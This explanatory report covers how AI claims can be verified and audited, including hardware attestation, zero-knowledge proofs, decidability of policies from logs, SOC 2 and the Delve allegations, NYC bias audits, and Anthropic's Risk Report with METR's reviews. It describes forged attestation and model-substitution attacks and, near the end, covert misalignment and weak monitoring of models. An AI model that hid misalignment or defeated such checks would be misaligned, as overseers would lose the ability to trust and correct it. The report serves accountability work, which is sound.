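If every check passes, the report supports the claim that these weights gave this answer to this question. The system can also attest to training, fine-tuning and evaluation. For the 94% score, the report would contain hashes of M, the test questions and the score itself.

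*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to cases where a developer won't show its weights to an auditor and the auditor won't show its test to the developer. Each sends encrypted files to a protected environment, which runs the test and publishes the result with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A customer can later receive an answer with evidence that the audited model produced it.

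Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the less compressed version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%. A signed score for a compressed copy can therefore be well below the score of the model that customers use.

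Graphics processors with built-in protection have removed most of the slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that NVIDIA's H100 processed 4–8% less text per second with protection on, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software. Training on eight B200s had an overhead of 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only performance and assumed that the protection works.

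Those figures leave out the time it takes to hash a model and produce a report, which matters most for short jobs. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, a single-question job with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the software had to hash the model first. A session of 50 questions needed only one hash and took 256 seconds instead of 227, about 13% longer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the strength of an attestation depends on how well the hardware works, how current the reference values are, and how far the checker trusts the manufacturer's attestation service. Recent attacks have bypassed the hardware protections. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed that a malicious cloud host could forge attestation reports from AMD processors using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers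 attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has published firmware updates.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) announced an attack that requires brief physical access to a server and parts costing $159. On Intel's system, it lets an attacker run altered software and still get a valid report that the approved software is running.

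Most intruders would struggle to get physical access, but a vendor that owns its servers already has it. If the vendor wanted to misrepresent which model it used, it would be well placed to forge the evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified their protocol but excluded physical attacks. Having an independent cloud company host the assistant would help, as long as the vendor couldn't access the machines.

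A customer may also check one machine and use another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes an attack in which a customer verifies a genuine server but unknowingly sends encrypted data to a malicious one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Reports that include a hash of the answer should still show which software produced it, but they wouldn't protect data already sent to the wrong machine.

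Even when the hardware works perfectly, it will sign the output of a flawed program. For example, if the test program counts some wrong answers as right, the hardware will sign the inflated score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The prover runs a computation on secret data and produces a proof that the result is correct. The checker can verify the proof without seeing the data or repeating the computation. For a language model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and must then use those weights in every proof.

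Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to test scores. The auditor chooses how to measure performance, and the developer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test material. The developer runs the model and proves that the result is

v = L(f(θ, S))

θ stands for the committed weights, S for the test material, f for the model's calculation and L for the measure of performance. The usual measure is the total surprisal of the text, but the auditor can choose another, such as the difference in performance between two groups. The order of the steps matters because the developer can't adapt the weights to questions it hasn't seen. If the auditor also writes new questions, the developer can't have trained the model on them.

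The proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so it couldn't support a claim such as "we trained M without customer data". It also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a score might differ slightly from the product's, which could matter if the score is close to a pass mark.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) addresses model substitution with a proof for each answer. The system proves each layer of the model separately and requires each layer's output commitment to match the next layer's input commitment, so a provider can't swap in another model's result partway through. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. They hide the weights from the auditor, but the provider still sees the customer's prompt.

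Generating cryptographic proofs of inference is still slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, and *DiFR* (2025) gives further results from earlier work.

| System | Model | Time to prove | What the time covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | Main operations, 512 tokens | Liang and colleagues |
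| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Main operations, 512 tokens | Liang and colleagues |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes, projected | One pass through the model | Wang |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | One inference run | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds, plus 986 for commitments | One pass through the model | *DiFR* |
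| A general-purpose compiler | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 seconds | One token | *DiFR* |

The rows are hard to compare because the systems cover different amounts of work and ran on different machines. Checking a proof is much faster than generating one, taking under half a second for zkLLMPoT and 2.4 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter model.

*DiFR* also cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, and the commitments another 23 days. This is probably too high, because it multiplies the time for one pass by 2,000. A provider can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment. One pass over a finished text also gives the model's probabilities for every token in it, and Liang and colleagues calculate their scores this way.

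Faster methods keep less of the model secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes one that took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole computation and about 12 milliseconds to check. The provider reveals the model's internal values along one path, and the weights involved, in a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. A developer that wants to keep all its weights secret would have to use the slower proofs.

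A provider might not need to prove every answer if customers could pick answers at random after receiving them and demand proofs. If a host substituted a cheaper model on 10% of requests, 29 demands would catch it with 95% probability, because the chance of missing every substitution is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If it substituted on 1%, 299 demands would be enough for the same probability. The outside test described earlier needed about 290 requests in the first case and about 24,500 in the second, because M's own answers sometimes look suspicious, whereas an honest host can prove all of its answers.

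At 388 seconds each, 29 proofs would take about three hours, which is short enough for an occasional audit. The host would have to serve the same rounded version of the model that it used for the proofs. Otherwise, small numerical differences could make an honest host's answers fail.

The checker still has to trust the mathematics and the proof software. Wang's scheme, for example, relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone must also establish that the commitment belongs to M version 3. If the developer published a weaker model's commitment under that name, every proof could be valid even though the model was mislabeled.

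### What a passing check supports

Brömme's paper separates what a mechanism supports from what readers may infer. It describes each piece of evidence by its event, claimed property, mechanism, assumptions, limitation and threat. For the assistant's prompt, the event is the March release and the claimed property is that the file is unchanged. The mechanism is a signed hash, which assumes that the private key is safe. The limitation is that the assistant may have loaded another prompt, and the threat is that someone alters the file later. Brömme hasn't tested the model on a working system, but its categories are easy to apply.

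The first three rows of the following table are based on Brömme's, and the others apply the same approach to the remaining methods.

| Mechanism | What a passing check supports | What the checker has to trust | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the recorded hash | The source of the recorded hash | Statements in the file are true |
| Signature | Someone with this key signed the record | The key's security and its link to the named signer | The signer was honest or had authority |
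| Outside timestamp | The hash existed by this time | The timestamping service | The recorded event happened at that time |
| Signed bill of materials | The signer listed these components and hashes | The signer, or the platform that observed the training | The list is complete, and the deployed system uses these components |
| Hardware attestation | The approved software ran with the recorded inputs and outputs | The manufacturer, the reference values and the hardware's resistance to attack | The software is correct or safe |
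| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave this result on this input | The mathematics, the proof software and whoever named the committed model | The test is meaningful, and customers get the same model |

Several of these methods let a developer keep its weights secret, so trade secrets become a weaker reason for refusing checks. But the insurer still depends on whoever wrote the claim and chose the test. If the vendor chose test T because M does well on it, a proof of the 94% score wouldn't show whether the assistant handles stolen-bicycle claims correctly.

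In the system by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor can keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. A customer then sees a signed score but can't tell whether the questions had anything to do with insurance. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so the customer relies on their judgement. The auditor could also publish the questions after the audit, but would then need new ones for the next audit.

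## Why policy documents are loosely tied to evidence

A signed hash can show that the insurance assistant's prompt still contains the line "Send payments above €500 to a reviewer", but not that a reviewer ever looked at a payment. For that, somebody has to turn the rule into a control, the control has to work for every payment above €500, and something has to record that it worked. Any of these can fail while the policy document keeps its approved wording and signature.

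### From a policy sentence to a record

In the insurer's case, the control is an approval step in the assistant's software that holds each payment above €500 until a reviewer releases it. The control operates when, for example, the software holds an €800 payment for a stolen bicycle and a reviewer examines the case. The record is the log entry for the reviewer's decision.

A control described in a policy may not exist. If the insurer's board adopts the €500 rule but nobody asks the vendor to build the approval step, the assistant will go on paying as before. Sometimes the policy itself is incomplete. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, give the example of a policy that requires periodic access reviews but doesn't specify who should carry them out or how often. An auditor who searched that policy for "access review" would find the term even if no employee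 had been assigned to do the reviews.

A control may also exist but not operate. An engineer might switch off the approval step during a busy week after a storm, or the step might cover bank transfers but not the vouchers that the assistant also issues. Neither would change the wording of the insurer's policy document.

If an insurer's reviewers approve payments by phone and keep no notes, the insurer follows its own rule but can't prove it. Saha and Shukla warn that a good policy doesn't show that anyone has put it into practice, and that a real practice may lack the documentation an audit needs.

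Software can help check what policies cover. Saha and Shukla built a program that takes a security control from a NIST catalogue, finds passages about it in an organisation's policies, and judges whether they cover it fully, partly or not at all. They compared its judgements with experts' on 1,007 controls. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false findings, was 88.54% for one organisation and 82.31% for another. The "partly" category is useful because a passage can be relevant to a control and still omit who is responsible. But the program reads only policies, so even a perfect score would not show whether anyone follows them.

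### Words with no agreed test

Suppose the insurer's rule read "payments are subject to appropriate human review where feasible", and an €800 payment went out at 3 a.m. without review. The insurer could reply that review wasn't feasible at night, or that a customer of twenty years didn't need it. An auditor couldn't refute either answer, because the rule doesn't define "feasible" or "appropriate".

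A better log wouldn't help until someone made the rule definite, which would make it easier to check but also easier to break. For example, "appropriate review" could become "a claims handler compares the photographs with the claim", and "where feasible" could become "payments above €500 that arise at night wait until morning".

### How the fields of a log limit the verdict

Even a definite rule may be impossible to check from the log. Nian and colleagues study structural policies, their term for rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". A checker that compares such a rule with a log returns comply, violate, or undecidable. The result is undecidable if the log lacks information needed to choose between the other two.

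Suppose the assistant's log for March contains 10,000 payments, 1,200 of them above €500. Each entry gives the time, the claim number, the amount, the recipient's account, the account in the customer's file, and when the assistant checked the photographs. The log has no field for an approver, and no other log records approvals.

Two different versions of March could produce identical logs. The same payments go out at the same times in both, but in one a reviewer approved all 1,200 large payments beforehand, and in the other nobody reviewed any. An auditor who has only the log must give both versions the same verdict, so either "comply" or "violate" will be wrong for one of them. The €500 rule is therefore undecidable from this log, and another million payments in the same format wouldn't change that.

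Nian and colleagues prove a general version. Each rule π has a set of required fields, F_π. If one of those fields is missing from the record of every step that could help to decide the rule, the result is undecidable, because a verdict needs every field in F_π. They concede that this isn't deep mathematics, but one omission in the design of a log can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

Much depends on which fields count as required, because other information can sometimes replace a missing one. If a second log showed that the assistant paid €800 four seconds after the customer's claim arrived, no person could have reviewed the claim, and the auditor could record a violation without an approver field. Such indirect evidence is better for proving violations than compliance. A gap of two days would leave time for a review but wouldn't show that one took place.

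Adding an approver field in April would help only if reviewers filled it in for every large payment, and it wouldn't show who approved payments in March. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. Recording it at the time adds little delay. They cite tests of Aegis, a program from their own research group that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and logs each call with the decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

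### The share of decidable policies

Nian and colleagues also define a measure for a whole set of rules, which is the share of the rules that can be decided from the log. Suppose the insurer has five rules for its assistant and tests them against the March log.

| Rule | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every payment above €500 beforehand | Amount, payment time, approver, approval time | Undecidable |
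| Payments go only to the account in the customer's file | Recipient's account, account in the file | Comply |
| No payment exceeds €5,000 | Amount | Violate (one payment of €5,200) |
| The assistant checks the photographs before it pays | Time of the check, payment time | Comply |
| No customer's name goes to an outside service | Contents of messages to outside services | Undecidable |

A reader can use the log to check three of the five rules, or 60%. If the insurer also logged the approver and the approval time, that share would rise to 80% for later months.

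The broken €5,000 rule raises the share as much as one that was followed, because the share measures what an auditor can find out, not how well the insurer behaves. Every rule also has the same weight, so the insurer could reach 80% by adding five easy rules, such as "every payment has a claim number", without improving its log. An organisation with no rules scores 100% by convention. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what share is good enough. For an auditor, the list of undecidable rules is probably more useful than the percentage.

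### Policy Cards

The missing approver field would be easier to notice before deployment if the €500 rule listed the evidence it needs. Policy Cards, a format Mavračić proposes, is partly based on this idea. A card is a JSON file, which is structured text that both people and programs can read. Its ten main sections cover matters such as the system's scope, its rules, its monitoring and the procedure for changing the card. Each rule has one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. On a card, the €500 rule might look like this:

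| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Insurance assistant |
| Action | Pay |
| Resource | Insurance claim |
| Condition | Amount above €500 |
| Effect | Require escalation |
| Required evidence | Reviewer's name, decision, time, amount, recipient |

A program called a validator checks each card for missing sections, impossible dates and similar faults. It also compares the evidence fields in the rules with those in the monitoring section, which defines the log. If the rule listed the reviewer's name and the log design didn't, the validator should report the mismatch before the assistant paid anyone. This works only if the insurer lists the evidence in the rule, which the part of the schema that Mavračić prints doesn't require.

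Cards also replace "where feasible" with exceptions that must each have an approver, a justification and a time limit. In Mavračić's example of a medical triage assistant, remote clinics can use an override for up to 12 hours, and the evidence must include a reference to approval by two people.

Precise rules can still leave gaps, as in another example, for a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay without asking if, among other conditions, the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the amount is at most 2,000 and the payee isn't new. It must escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or if a new payee would get 1,000 or more. It must refuse if there is a sanctions match. None of the printed rules covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known payee, or of 500 to a new one. The full card may cover these cases, but none of the validator's checks that Mavračić lists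 would detect such a gap.

The bank's card treats an override without approval by two people as a critical failure. The log fields that Mavračić names include escalation references but not the approvers' names. An auditor could tell whether this rule was followed only if the reference led to a record with both names. The bank also keeps the log for 90 days, so an auditor who arrived on 1 December to check the whole year would find nothing from before September.

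Mavračić wrote cards for banking, triage and military planning, and reports that they passed the validator, which tests their format. Mavračić doesn't report a trial in which an agent worked under a card, so it is unclear how reliably agents would follow one. The paper suggests that a gateway between the agent and other systems could enforce the rules, or that the agent could read and apply them itself. A gateway would provide better evidence, because without one, the agent would be reporting on itself.

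Some policies cannot be encoded at all. Nian and colleagues give the example "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". A program can search a message for names and addresses, but in a village of forty people, "the broken window at the bakery" may also identify the customer, depending on what the recipient already knows.

A rule can also look precise because the difficult judgement happens elsewhere. "Escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or more" is easy to check against a log that contains the score. But the rule catches risky payments only if the software gives them high scores, and the card doesn't establish that it does. Mavračić similarly suggests encoding ethical aims, for example as fairness thresholds. An assistant could meet a threshold for equal payout rates and still make some customers wait much longer than others.

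### Compliance results in a standard format

Policy Cards mainly standardise rules. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for test results as well. It extends OSCAL, a NIST format for security controls and assessments. FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, requires OSCAL. The extension adds 16 properties that cover, for example, the measure to calculate, the threshold and the reason for it, the risk behind the control, and whether a failure should stop the work or only trigger a warning.

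A developer adds a few lines to the training program. The software calculates each measure, compares it with the threshold and writes the result to an OSCAL file, along with records such as data hashes. If a control fails, the software also adds an item to a repair plan. The training run that produces the model also produces the evidence, so nobody has to reconstruct it months later for an auditor.

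Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 German loan records and on a system that labels anatomical structures in CT scans. The credit model passed four of its five controls. It failed the comparison of age groups, with a ratio of 0.286 where the control required more than 0.50.

The comparison of women and men required a ratio above 0.80, and the table of results gives 0.818, which passes. But the text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. A program that checked only whether the file was valid OSCAL would accept either one, so someone still has to repeat the calculation.

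The method doesn't yet cover language models or the organisational duties in the EU AI Act, and the working version covers only the period before a system goes on the market. Checking the €500 rule on live payments would require a monitoring program that the paper only outlines. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software, so a trial by an independent auditor would be more convincing.

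### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 attest

Most buyers never see a vendor's controls or logs. They see a certificate or an auditor's report.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation manages its AI work. According to Mavračić, the standard requires procedures for analysing the organisation's context, planning operations and continually evaluating performance. A certificate means an outside body has found that the management system meets the standard. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call certification the strongest sign of due diligence available today, but add that it covers organisational governance and doesn't supply the technical evidence the EU AI Act demands. The insurer could have a certificate and a sound procedure for writing AI rules even if its assistant had ignored the €500 rule throughout March.

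A SOC 2 report is more closely tied to daily operation. In this US format, independent accountants examine a company's controls for security, availability, privacy and similar matters. The company describes its system and lists its controls, and the accountants design the tests, report the results and give an overall opinion. Chio, who runs a company that sells software for assessing vendors, explains in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that a Type II report confirms that specific controls worked during a set period. Such a report could be good evidence that the insurance vendor removed former employees' access to its servers from January to March.

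However, the report covers only the listed controls. If the vendor left the approval step for large payments off the list, it could receive a clean report even though nobody had tested that step. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises buyers to ask which systems the report covers, when the tests took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. A SOC 2 report also can't replace test T, because sound security controls don't show how well model M answers insurance questions.

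Auditors can't test some controls because nothing triggers them during the audit period. For example, if the vendor had no security incident, auditors can't observe how it responds to one. They normally say so in the report, and an honest report may contain several such notes.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for a customer of the US compliance start-up Delve, accused the company of producing reports without genuine audits (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The evidence included draft reports linked from a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open. DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them, in the section where each company is supposed to describe its own system.

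According to DeepDelver, some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer supplied a description of the company. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and marked training, background checks and device security as complete for employees who had done none of them.

Shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud because companies that buy the same template will have text in common, but identical test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor concluded that a control on changes to key personnel could not be tested because the company had made no significant changes in the period. If each company had an independent 5% chance of such a change in three months, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about one in 590,000. The conclusion about security incidents was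 also missing the same word in all 259. These files were drafts that an auditor could have corrected before signing, but DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed without correcting them.

Delve denies the allegations. After an email about the leak reached customers in December 2025, its chief executive told them that the claims were false and their reports valid. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that, in a fuller reply in April 2026, the company denied providing fake audits and blamed a malicious actor who, it believes, bought its service under false pretences and stole data. Delve described policy templates as standard across the industry, but apologised for growing too fast and falling short of its own standard, and offered every customer a free new audit. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve,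 parted ways with it.

On 21 May 2026 Chio wrote that the allegations remained unproven, and no court ruling on them has come to light since. A data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI training data, was followed by lawsuits, including a class action against Mercor filed in California on 1 April. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, connects Mercor to Delve, but the class action filing doesn't establish anything about Delve's audits.

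The pattern became visible only when someone compared hundreds of reports, so a customer with a single report could hardly have noticed it. A customer can still test one report by asking for the records behind it.

### The case for general policies

Precise rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Under the €500 rule, a fraudster could file ten claims of €490 each and collect €4,900 without review. A general rule, such as "the claims manager must stop payments that a careful claims handler would question", covers this trick and others that nobody has invented yet. Developers' safety frameworks also have to allow for abilities that no model has shown so far.

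General policies also assign responsibility. Saha and Shukla count this among the main purposes of security policies, along with setting requirements and establishing accountability. If the ten payments go out, the general rule identifies who has to explain why, whereas an approval step set at €500 would have worked as designed and nobody would have broken the €500 rule.

The insurer could keep the general rule and require a record of how the claims manager applies it. For example, the manager could be required to examine unusual payments every week and write down each decision with the reason. An auditor could then check whether the manager had done so in all 52 weeks. Another experienced claims handler would have to read the reasons and look at the cases to judge whether the decisions were good.

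## What an audit can conclude from documents

An auditor who visits the insurer could read its files, watch its staff work, or test the assistant. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of forensic software, uses a definition of "audit" that covers all three: an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. A customer who reads "independently audited" on the vendor's website therefore still has to find out what the auditor examined.

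### Documents, processes and running systems

| Target of the audit | What the auditor does in the insurance case | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Compares the system card, the internal rules and the technical file with a list of required contents and with each other | The documents contain what they should and don't contradict each other | Statements in them may be false |
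| Process | Interviews staff and checks a sample of releases and approvals against the written procedure | Staff followed the procedure in the sampled cases | The procedure may not suit the risk |
| Running system | Sends test claims to the live assistant and compares its actions with the rules | This version behaved this way on these tests | It may behave differently on other claims or after an update |

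Testing the system gives the most direct evidence, and the auditor can calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose the auditor submits 300 test claims above €500 and the assistant holds every one for review. By the same calculation as for randomly demanded proofs, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such claims are paid without review, provided the test claims resemble real ones. With 1,200 large payments a month, up to about 12 could still go unreviewed.

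The auditor has to study the process to find out whether reviewers look at the photographs before they click "approve", or whether the vendor repeats its tests after each update, because the 300 claims wouldn't show this. Reading the documents takes much less work than examining the claims or studying the process, so a regulator with thousands of files and few staff will usually start there. It can reveal a missing version number or two conflicting accuracy figures, but not how many payments went out unreviewed.

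### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor must calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

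US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could meet the audit requirement by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The city's rules call for historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool assessed. Several employers may pool their records, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, but the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from.

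For *Auditing the Audits*, a paper presented at a 2025 conference on fairness and accountability, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city had no public collection. Some employers and auditors also erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

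Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that over 98% of them use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. This doesn't prove that hundreds of companies broke New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier researchers who call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

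The published ratios also leave out applicants who don't state their sex or race, because the auditor can't assign them to a group. Suppose that in the example above another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 8 of them. The women's impact ratio would be 0.67 if those 8 were all men and the other 12 all women, but almost 1 if the 8 were women and the 12 men. Only 9% of applicants left the question blank, yet the published 0.8 is consistent with both results. Gerchick and colleagues found that once they allowed for missing data, the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

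They also criticise measures that don't match how employers use the tools. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get interviews. The ratio for interviews is 0.25, and the law's formula doesn't include it.

Pooling employers' data causes a similar problem, because a tool can have a good ratio across fifty firms but a bad ratio at one of them. Test data may describe people who never applied for the job.

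A job seeker who reads a summary can conclude that an auditor calculated these ratios from the data described. News reports from 2023 went much further, saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias.

### Two readings of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper.

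Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could have several of these problems, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department says there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to commit to a full investigation of the 17.

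Still, 1 and 17 are very different results from the same companies. According to the Comptroller, the department did not use its formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged potential violations, though both were available. Even an audit of documents depends on a good checklist and on someone who understands the statistics.

The sample limits what either reading can establish. The names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union about companies that had posted bias audits, so the 32 couldn't include an employer that used a tool but posted no audit.

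To check the complaints process, the Comptroller's staff reviewed documents and also made test calls to the city's 311 line. In 75% of the calls about hiring tools, the complaint never reached the department. One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The test calls suggest that the department may have received very few complaints because they weren't getting through, so the low number is weak evidence that employers were complying.

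The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It plans to use interviews, system documentation and demonstrations of the tools in future investigations, so its staff should see more than the posted summaries.

### A DNA standard that laboratories met

More detailed audit standards have problems too. Jin and colleagues studied one for probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, including mixtures from several people. The makers of one product, STRmix, say it has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

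An analyst enters the DNA profile from the crime scene, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10,000 might mean that the DNA results are 10,000 times as probable if the suspect and two unknown people contributed as they are if three unknown people did. The estimate of the number of contributors can change the ratio considerably.

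Before a laboratory uses the software in real cases, it has to do a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. One aim is to find the operational range, the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has demonstrated acceptable performance. Federal courts in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had established.

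The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020. Jin and colleagues took five public validation reports from laboratories of different sizes and judged that all five could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with the standard's intended aims.

| What the standard's authors wanted | What the five reports contained |
|---|---|
| Tests of the whole process, including the people who use the software | Mainly narrow measurements of the software |
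| Limits on use, based on failures in the tests | Errors that the laboratories avoided calling failures, and no such limits |
| Enough documentation for a third party to evaluate the study | Claims without crucial details needed to verify them |

The standard leaves important concepts undefined and often requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" a factor, so a laboratory could comply by writing a paragraph about samples with very little DNA while testing hardly any of them.

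A defence lawyer whose client is linked to a poor-quality DNA mixture from four people needs to know how often the laboratory's software made errors on such mixtures. A statement that the study complied with ASB 018 doesn't give that error rate, and the report may not either. Yet in *U.S. v. Anderson* the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

Jin and colleagues examined only five reports, and what the laboratories wrote may differ from what they did. A laboratory may have run better tests than it reported, but a court that has only the report can't give it credit for them. Auditors of AI systems could avoid part of this problem by requiring vendors to run a minimum set of tests and state where the system failed, rather than asking them to "consider" its weaknesses.

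### From a safety framework to a risk report

Developers of frontier models mostly write their own standards. Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report should describe the threats Anthropic takes seriously, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and regards it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

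Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including an updated threshold for automated AI research. A reviewer checking whether the company crossed its threshold therefore needs to establish which version applied.

The report makes eight main claims in its case on misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, for which Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. A third is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. A reviewer can accept that risk is low while rejecting much of this argument.

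### What METR concluded from private evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access to the internal version of the August report but no wider access to the company. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on alignment training and safeguards.

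If risk is low because training and safeguards work, it might stay low for the next model, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, the judgement needs new support each time capabilities improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

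Some of the evidence that worried them was not public, including examples in the internal version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have seen that the argument relied partly on monitoring, but not how weak those examples made the monitoring look.

METR later looked at a different part of the same report with much deeper access. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic supplied internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR interviewed employees. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

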